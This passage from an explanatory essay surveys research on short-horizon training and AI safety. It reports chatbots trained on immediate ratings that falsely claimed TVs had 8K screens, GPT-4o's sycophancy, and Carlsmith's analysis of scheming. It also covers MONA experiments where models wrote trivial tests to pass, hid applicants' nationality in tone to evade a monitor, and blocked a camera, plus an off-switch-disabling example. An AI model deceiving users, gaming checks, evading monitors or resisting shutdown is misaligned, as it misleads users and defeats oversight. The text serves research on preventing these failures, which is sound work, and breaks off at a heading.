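Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people about restaurants, online courses and products in an online shop. Each setting has ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants, and the user chooses one of three options or none. Every option has a price and eight features, and the description of each feature may be positive, negative or missing. Only the chatbot sees all this information, so the user has to ask it about the options.

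True utility is 0 if the user buys nothing and −1 if the chosen option doesn't meet the user's requirement. If the option is suitable, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid, so someone who pays $1,500 for a laptop when the cheapest suitable one is $1,000 gets 0.67. Satisfaction is a rating from 1 to 5, which Liang and colleagues rescaled to between −1 and 1.

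The chatbots were two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the user, the judge and the world model. For each task, it supplied 10,000 preferences for training and 1,000 for validation. Liang and colleagues then trained the chatbots with PPO, the algorithm from the bricklaying experiment, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the preferences without a separate reward model. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop.

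| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight from the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, user satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. Because only an unsuitable choice scores below zero, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something that failed their requirement. Those users would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did, while the version trained on hindsight correctly said that no option had one.

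PPO led to lower utility than DPO under immediate feedback. That fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimizing an incomplete objective more strongly can do more harm, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways. In the restaurant and course tests, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback improved utility.

The effects partly carried over to other tasks. Llama-3-8B answered 57% of the question-answering items correctly on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise fabricated statements. Its accuracy fell to 50% after RLHF on shopping conversations alone, but was 58% after hindsight training.

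Liang and colleagues checked the results with 200 participants. Each received a requirement, questioned one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots using a menu of set questions and decided whether to buy a product. Right after deciding, participants rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight 3.69. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. True utility was −0.16 with the first and 0.43 with the second. The regret rate, which depends on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first and 23% with the second. With the first chatbot, people's immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done.

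A company that looked only at immediate ratings could not have told these two chatbots apart. Still, the experiments support a narrower claim than the theory does. All the ratings used in training came from a language model rather than people. The chatbots were also far behind leading systems by the time Liang and colleagues published the work at a conference in July 2026, and a more capable model could be better at either honesty or persuasion. The smaller world model still produced positive utility, which is reassuring about modest errors, but checking whether a product meets a stated requirement is easy to simulate.

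The problem in these experiments also exists from the start, since the television already lacks an 8K screen when the chatbot recommends it and the buyer finds out afterwards. The study is therefore good evidence about hidden facts but weaker evidence about harm that builds up, such as debt or the loss of a skill. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture complex processes with several stages. Their method also works only during training, and foreseeing harm before a deployed system acts is a separate problem.

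### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with a commercial system. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people without justification. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

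OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its later post, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

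OpenAI's checks before release had much the same short horizon as the training signal. The model generally did well on standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

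Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It was also changing how it used feedback so that long-term user satisfaction would count heavily.

OpenAI's account is weaker causal evidence than the shopping experiments. It is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and neither post reports a test in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs signal. But unlike the experiments, it concerns ratings from real users of a widely used product.

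### Does flattery do harm over weeks?

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the problem extends across the whole field. They define *alignment myopia* as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They review possible harms to four aspects of well-being: thinking skills, relationships, emotional life, and people's sense of identity and agency. For example, an assistant that finishes a student's work may get an excellent rating while the student fails to learn the skill.

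The paper reports no new experiment, and its evidence ranges from controlled trials to speculation about society as a whole. Denton and colleagues don't claim that training on immediate preferences is the only cause, and they note that long-term effects are hard to attribute to particular model behaviours because so much else happens in people's lives. They also cite benefits, including lower chronic loneliness among users of AI companions who already have moderate social networks.

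One of the strongest studies they cite is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal problems with a chatbot in 12 sessions or were in a control group without one. Those with a chatbot were randomly assigned a sycophantic one, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, or one that challenged them. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody, because uncritical agreement could do the most harm there.

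At the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family, with a gap 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, intellectual humility, or emotional well-being. The drop in social satisfaction is small and came from a measure the researchers had preregistered as exploratory, so it needs replication.

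The study also casts doubt on long-term satisfaction as a training target. People rated the sycophantic chatbot as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one throughout the three weeks, and their feeling of being understood grew faster with it. A developer who averaged these ratings over the three weeks would probably still have preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Denton and colleagues describe the same mistake in recommender systems. Platforms that had optimised for clicks moved to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back. This measure covered a longer period but still left out harm, so it could reward addictive use.

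Other trials point more to a lack of benefit than to harm. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being didn't improve. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the follow-up came two weeks later and that 60% followed the advice even on severe personal issues and high-stakes recommendations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found in a month-long study that a chatbot built to seek a relationship with its users improved their mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than one built to avoid it. The effect faded with repetition and didn't improve psychological or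 social health.

None of these trials covers the whole path from early ratings to later harm. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their chatbot to be sycophantic, so they measured the effects of sycophancy but didn't test its causes. Liang and colleagues showed that immediate ratings can cause deception, but they did so in a simulated shop. The claim that today's training methods are weakening people's relationships or skills is still an inference from combining results like these.

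### Who decides which outcome counts?

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that providers offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but weeks of such answers can keep the user from assessing the situation honestly, and someone rating a single answer can't see that effect.

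It is difficult to assign credit for a later outcome to individual responses. If a user reports regret after 40 conversations, the training algorithm has one number to judge hundreds of responses. Anderson and colleagues suggest several signals that take different amounts of effort to collect. The easiest is to score each response for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, though someone would first have to verify that these qualities lead to better outcomes. The hardest is to follow users for days or weeks and compare entire series of conversations by how they turned out.

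As a middle option, developers could train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from a conversation in progress. This risks reintroducing foresight feedback, because the chatbot can learn to produce conversations that the predictor rates highly. *Potential-based shaping*, a technique that Anderson and colleagues mention, offers some protection. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ(s) is the predicted value of the current state and Φ(s′) that of the next. Over a whole run these additions largely cancel out, so a poor prediction doesn't change which policy is best. But the total reward must still include the real outcome, so someone has to define and measure it.

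In the shopping experiments, the outcome was easy to judge because the user had stated a requirement, but there is no such test for advice about whether to leave a partner or a career. A developer who trains a chatbot to disagree with people for their own good is choosing a view of the good life for them. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. They want developers to state whose welfare a system optimises, over what period and according to which values, but they don't propose a way to settle disagreements about the answers.

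Anderson and colleagues would leave much of the decision to the user, who could choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that helps think a problem through, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly justify any pushback, and the user could overrule it. The researchers concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Follow-up questions about people's private lives also raise privacy concerns, so the researchers would collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers.

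It isn't clear that letting people choose their chatbot would protect those most at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that prevention will depend mainly on changes to the models, which would put the decision back with the developer. However, the chatbots had no labels and each conversation lasted only three turns. Someone who wants coaching, and knows that one option is a coach, might choose differently.

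Asking users afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem either. The model Liang and colleagues use assumes that a person's preferences are fixed, but months of advice can change what they want. Someone who cut off a friend with a chatbot's encouragement may sincerely report no regrets, partly because the chatbot has kept telling them they were right.

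## Is a short horizon a fault or a safeguard?

Cut-offs leave later harm uncounted, but some safety researchers want to give AI systems short horizons on purpose. If a coding agent's score is final this afternoon, it gains nothing by planting a hidden account on the company's servers for use next month. It also has no reason to behave well today just to be trusted with more access later. Researchers call such systems *myopic* and hope that the same indifference that makes them careless about the future will also keep them from trying to control it.

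### Agents that gain nothing later

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. At every step, it uses what it has learned about its surroundings to simulate the next N steps from the present state. It then finds the policy that earns the most reward in that simulation and takes that policy's first action.

An agent that plans only N steps ahead never works on new capabilities that would take longer than that to be useful, so its overseers have fewer hidden purposes to look for. Holtman adds that mistakes in how the reward function values the far future have no immediate effect on safety, and that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

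However, a reward function that values the far future correctly has no immediate effect either. Suppose the agent plans N = 10 steps ahead and stores a chemical in a tank that will leak after 30 steps. The leak doesn't count when the agent chooses the tank. The planning window moves forward with the agent, unlike a fixed cut-off, so the leak begins to count at step 20. The agent can then prevent it if ten steps are enough, but not if the only way to do so was to choose a better tank. If delaying the leak takes little effort, the agent may also keep postponing it to just beyond the window.

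The safeguard works only if every dangerous plan takes longer than N steps, and a more capable agent may need fewer. The agent also needs a reasonably accurate model of the world. Holtman warns, in discussing a related design with a stop button, that a wrong prediction or a random exploratory action can still cause damage, and that no technique can eliminate this risk.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines the cut-off with a physical barrier. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero. Nothing BoMAI writes can therefore affect the outside world until all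 the rewards for that episode are final, so seizing power there couldn't raise its score, even if it were capable of doing so.

The argument depends on a room that no information can leave and a computer that nobody has tampered with. It also depends on the true environment being among the hypotheses that BoMAI considers. This makes the agent impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

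BoMAI must also believe that its rewards are final. Its experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that reward is whatever the operator gives and the hypothesis that reward is whatever a certain memory cell in the computer ends up holding. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the cell. Cohen and colleagues therefore multiply each hypothesis's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, once for each unit of memory the hypothesis needs to simulate an episode. Modelling the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so a small β favours hypotheses that leave the outside world out.

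Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to dangerous hypotheses approaches zero as β does. The proof assumes that dangerous hypotheses need more memory. The only empirical support for this is that successful reinforcement learning programs tend to use more memory in larger environments. The result also holds only in the long run, and for the early episodes Cohen and colleagues offer informal arguments.

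An agent that doesn't seek power can still do harm. If the operator asks BoMAI for a cancer treatment, it might propose one that damages the heart ten years later. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has a reason to be correct only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer. They consider this fault safe to fix by trial and error. For example, operators who discover that one proposal was wrong could ask BoMAI for the best argument against the next. But with a ten-year delay, many patients could receive the treatment before anyone learned of the error.

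### Does avoiding later harm require a goal about the future?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether an AI system might perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, which he calls *scheming*. His subjective probability of this is about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

Short horizons look attractive as a defence, but Carlsmith points out that developers want harmlessness to extend far beyond the conversation. A chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade, and no system should carry out a short task in a way that poisons the drinking water a century from now. Combined with his view that training for long-term goals makes scheming more likely, this gives an argument with three premises:

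1. Developers want a system to avoid harm that arrives long after its task.
2. A system avoids such harm only if it has a goal of steering the later future.
3. Goals about the later future make scheming more likely.

If all three premises are true, making a system less likely to cause delayed harm makes it more likely to scheme. The first premise is hard to reject. The third rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurements, but the reasoning is plausible, because deceiving people during training to gain power later makes sense only for a system that wants something later. A system that only wants reward within the current episode may still fake good behaviour or try to escape to get it. Carlsmith is particularly concerned about this when the episode is long.

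The second premise is the weak one, because a chatbot can refuse to help with a bomb based on the request alone. Developers can reward that refusal immediately, so the chatbot's objective doesn't need to include the later explosion. Refusing to cause harm is also different from making sure the harm never happens. A system that maximised the chance of clean water in a hundred years would have a reason to stop anyone who might poison it, and to keep enough power to do so for the whole century. It wouldn't need that power just to refuse to poison the water itself. As Carlsmith notes, far more plans would leave the water unpoisoned than would make a company a billion dollars by the end of next year. Most plans leave the water safe, so the task is to rule out those that don't.

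Somebody still has to identify those exceptions. A rule against helping with bombs works because people already know what bombs do, but a new industrial process may contaminate groundwater in a way no rule covers. Carlsmith suggests that people could forecast such effects themselves. In his toy example, a user wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year and asks for plans and next steps from an AI that cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the user can recognise good steps without being able to invent them, the AI gets the most reward by suggesting good ones. The user can therefore pursue a long-term goal with the help of an AI that has only a short-term one.

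If the user can't recognise good steps, Carlsmith expects the AI to propose plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for a takeover. That may be the lesser danger, but such a plan could still poison the groundwater in 20 years, which is the sort of harm developers want to avoid. He also takes seriously the worries that some important tasks may be too hard for people to check, that developers may try and fail to give a system short-term goals, and that someone could easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a long-term one.

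So a system can avoid later harm without aiming to steer the future, as long as someone forecasts the harm and the forecast influences what the system does.

### How MONA divides the work

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this division of labour into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers developed it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the expected return. MONA keeps only the immediate reward and adds a rating from an overseer:

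r(now) + approval(now)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much a step improves prospects for the rest of the task, made without observing what the step leads to. Training reinforces each step only for its own reward and approval, so later rewards and approval don't make it more likely. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps the overseer judged worthwhile before seeing their results. Since training can happen offline, the overseer can judge slowly and thoroughly, and could even commission a research project before rating a step.

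MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It is designed for hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. Farquhar and colleagues use Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has this incentive on later states and rewards.

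As in RLHF, harm that arrives after the task lowers the score only if the overseer expects it.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Two used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward could reinforce the first step.

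In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the first model earned reward when its code passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its training score was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA led to a lower training score but better code. These results come from ten training runs per method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had initially prompted the model to be a bad programmer, which they believe affected learning in subtle ways.

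The second task was to approve or reject loan applications without considering nationality. The model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing the applicant's income with their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

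With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh teacher, whom the data marked for approval, the rewrite described the finances favourably. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it emphasised how little money was left after expenses. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality.

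The third task was a small grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the intended solution uses one box. The agent can earn almost twice as much by blocking the camera and then pushing in two. Blocking the camera increases the reward only later, and the MONA agent never learned to do it. As the researchers lengthened the optimisation horizon, agents became more likely to learn to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors some horizon gave good results without hacking.

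MONA reduces performance when people can't recognise a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players at the time, so an overseer would probably have rated it badly, but it turned out to be brilliant. Because of this loss in performance, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and to consider MONA where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable.

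MONA does not stop a model from cheating within a single step, so each step has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. In the programming task, for example, the model could still use its second step to write code that checks for the expected tests and returns the right answers.

The overseer in the camera game was also unrealistically good, because the researchers calculated its approval from the behaviour they wanted. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with simple classifiers that learned to predict whether the agent would behave as intended or hack the reward.

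| Training in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published result but are not an independent replication. The third comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. In 88% of cases, that agent neither solved the task as intended nor hacked the reward. Heath acknowledges that an agent this unskilled has little opportunity to hack it, so the zero hacking rate is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs.

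### Approval or hindsight?

An overseer's approval is a form of foresight feedback, and Liang and colleagues found that a chatbot can learn to manipulate such feedback. MONA can't prevent this when the manipulation takes a single step. For example, an overseer who believes the false claim about the 8K television will approve the recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent flattery or similar one-step hacks, and under their theorem the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives.

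They nevertheless argue against hindsight feedback for future systems with superhuman abilities. They would keep judging actions in advance and rely on other methods, such as giving overseers better tools, to catch manipulation within a step. Their main evidence is a variant of the loan task in which a fixed model made the loan decision from the rewritten application, and the result replaced the overseer's rating. The agent being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed model's decisions came to depend on it.

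Liang and colleagues' method is similar in that a simulated user acts on the chatbot's advice and the result determines the rating. The important difference is that the score in the simulated shop depended on whether the product met the user's stated requirement, which was what the designers cared about. The loan task instead rewarded decisions based on nationality, which the designers had forbidden. So each team chose a task that suited its argument, and neither tested its method on the other team's task.

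Hindsight is safer when the outcome is easy to check, the system can't interfere with the check, and the main danger is that the system will mislead the person rating it. Buying a television is one such case. Approval is safer when the system can tamper with the evidence, for example by blocking the camera, or can get a good score by forbidden means. If the harm occurs after the simulation stops, hindsight has little advantage, because the rater can't see the harm with either method.

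Many designs fall between the two. Farquhar and colleagues rank several by how much the approval depends on what the agent actually achieves. They consider it safest for an overseer to ask whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. Judging simulated outcomes is riskier, and judging the real outcome of the whole task recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Even experts who only make predictions can lead an overseer to approve a hack unknowingly. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining why.

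Another way to protect approval is to limit what the agent can tell the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on the weaknesses of short-sighted agents, shows why this is difficult through the example of an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The novel may persuade an overseer who reads it, but its effects are hard to predict without reading it. Overseers could reject anything they can't assess, but this would limit the agent to actions with immediate, easily explained benefits.

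### Short-sighted training, far-sighted behaviour

Every proposal so far assumes that an agent with a short-term objective will behave as if later events didn't matter. *Open Problems with Myopia* questions this with the example of a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes away 10 in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. An agent that doesn't is giving up reward now for reward later, as a system would if it behaved well in training to get its way after release.

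An agent that maximises only its present reward might still not press the button if it believes that the agent in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor pressed too, so it gains 1 point from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If it doesn't press, it can infer that its predecessor didn't either, and it gets 0. Uncertainty can have the same effect. If pressing instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know which step it is on should hold back once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. An agent could also have a goal that is short-sighted but wrong, such as never pressing the button.

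These are thought experiments about sophisticated agents, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports far-sighted behaviour in programs too simple for such reasoning. In one experiment, a program played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step, so a program that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, only the present reward counts, so the program should learn to defect.

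A basic learning algorithm learned to defect, but it often cooperated instead when the researchers added population-based training. This method runs many copies of a program, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and adjusts their learning settings. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but copies that had cooperated earlier later collected the benefit, so they looked like the best performers and the selection process kept them. Larger populations made cooperation more likely.

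Even without selection, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs of Q-learning with γ = 0. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it had generally cooperated on the step before too. It then credited its current action with the point that the previous one had earned.

Cooperation is harmless in this game, but a system can also raise its future score by changing people. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose readers become more interested in the topics it shows them and use it less if it shows them articles they don't like. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change more and faster, and the mix of readers change faster. Some of this change happens under any recommender in the simulation. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared,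 population-based training increased the change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders benefited from changing their audience.

A company could recreate this process by hand if it trained a recommender on immediate clicks but each month kept whichever version retained the most users. It would then be selecting for the long-term influence that the training objective left out. A developer who sets γ to zero therefore also has to check how the company chooses between versions.

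Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by moving the programs between copies of the environment at every step, so that one program's investment benefited another. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the basic algorithm in most settings, but cooperation remained as high as 20% with a small population and very frequent selection. The method didn't work well in the news simulation, which is closer to a real product.

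## Can an agent be penalised for effects that arrive later?

An objective can cover many years and still leave out harm that nobody thought to include. Since no designer can list every vase an agent might break, some researchers subtract a penalty for changing the world at all. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write such an objective as

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much impact counts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply the idea to each step of reinforcement learning. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives

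r(s, a) − β × d(new state; baseline state)

The *baseline* is the course of events with which the designer compares the agent's effects, d is the distance between the two states, and β is the weight of the penalty. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, but a large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. Walking through a vase saves the agent only a little time, so the same β can make it go around the vase.

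### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline penalises the agent for every change since then, including changes it didn't cause. That gives the agent a reason to interfere, for example by taking a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.

*Inaction since the start* compares the present world with the one that would exist now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never turned on. They suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that this world is a real possibility. The agent isn't penalised for events that would have happened anyway, because they happen in both worlds.

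However, this baseline can reward *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step for this departure and 18 steps remain. It can keep the vase safe and lose 18 points, or put the vase back on the belt and lose only a few. With several of the distance measures the researchers tried, the agent collected the 50 points and put the vase back.

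Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid this by comparing with *inaction at the last step*, meaning what would happen at each step if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalised for rescuing the vase when it lifts the vase off the belt. On the next step, the vase is safe even if the agent does nothing, so there is no continuing penalty to escape.

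### Measuring the distance

A designer could measure how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline state. But this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases adds nothing to the penalty for breaking one. *Relative reachability*, the measure Krakovna and colleagues propose, looks at every possible state y instead:

d = average over y of max(R(baseline; y) − R(now; y), 0)

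R(x; y) is 1 if the world is already in state y, falls as the agent needs more steps to get from x to y, and is 0 if the agent can't reach y. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage.

*Attainable utility*, the measure Turner and colleagues use, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. These are extra goals that the agent never has to pursue. The penalty is

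sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted return the agent could get on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough, because spilling paint or wrecking equipment gets in the way of many goals at once. They count increases as well as decreases, because an agent that dodges shutdown keeps more options open, and a penalty on decreases alone would miss that.

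### The falling vase

The last-step baseline can miss delayed effects. It compares what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing one step earlier. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is in the air, while in the baseline it is still in the agent's hand, but it is intact in both cases. One step before the vase hits the ground, it is already falling, so it breaks in the baseline too, and the agent is not penalised for breaking it.

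Looking at the agent's options detects some of these cases, since a falling vase that nobody can catch is already lost to every goal that needs it. But Q assumes the agent will act as well as possible from the next step on, so if the agent could still catch the vase, its options look almost unchanged, even if it has no reason to catch it.

In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch at once, it can get a return of 1/(1−γ). Waiting lowers the attainable return by only 1, because the agent can still disable the switch on the second step, so the penalty for disabling it at once is 1. Compared with actually shutting down, the difference would be 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments.

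*Inaction rollouts* fix both cases. A rollout simulates what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the baseline state. The dropped vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, so the agent is penalised for the breakage as soon as it lets go.

The comparison still has to stop or fade somewhere. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over all later steps:

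(1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

where Vₖ is the value of the agent's options k steps into the rollout. A permanent loss that begins after k steps therefore counts for γᵏ of its full size, so late harm fades from the penalty just as it does from a discounted objective. A designer could choose a γ closer to 1 for the rollouts, but would then need a model of the world that stays accurate for longer.

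### A car at a red light

Rollouts charge the agent at the right moment for a vase it drops, but not for every delayed effect. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, describes a car that has to drive along a straight road from A to B. (Vika is the name under which Krakovna posts on the forum where the essay appeared.)

The car starts at rest at A, in state s₀. If it accelerates, it reaches s₁, where it is heading for a red light while a pedestrian crosses. The car keeps a constant speed unless the agent intervenes, so if the agent does nothing at s₁, the car runs the light, hits the pedestrian (s₂) and drives on (s₃). The agent can instead brake at s₁ to stop the car (s₄), then accelerate again once the road is clear (s₅).

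At s₀ the agent compares accelerating with doing nothing. The car hits the pedestrian in the rollout after accelerating and stays at A in the other. The agent is therefore penalised for the collision when it accelerates, before the collision happens. At s₁ it compares braking with doing nothing, and doing nothing now means hitting the pedestrian. Driving on matches the baseline and adds no penalty, while braking departs from it and may add one. Braking also doesn't remove the penalty given at s₀.

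Suppose the agent gets 10 points for reaching B, loses 1 for waiting at the light and is penalised 6 for hitting the pedestrian. If we ignore all other penalties, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Inaction at the last step | Inaction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the red light | **4** | 4 |
| Stop at the light, then drive on | 3 | **9** |

Under the last-step baseline, raising the penalty never makes the agent drive carefully. Both driving plans incur the same penalty at s₀, so stopping at the light always scores one point less than running it. The agent therefore either hits the pedestrian or stays at A. With a penalty of 20, running the light scores −10 and stopping scores −11, so the agent stays at A. With a baseline of inaction since the start, the agent is penalised only if it hits the pedestrian, so it stops at the light whenever the collision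 penalty exceeds the point lost by waiting.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. An agent opens the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the last-step baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door before this happens.

### Good and bad offsetting

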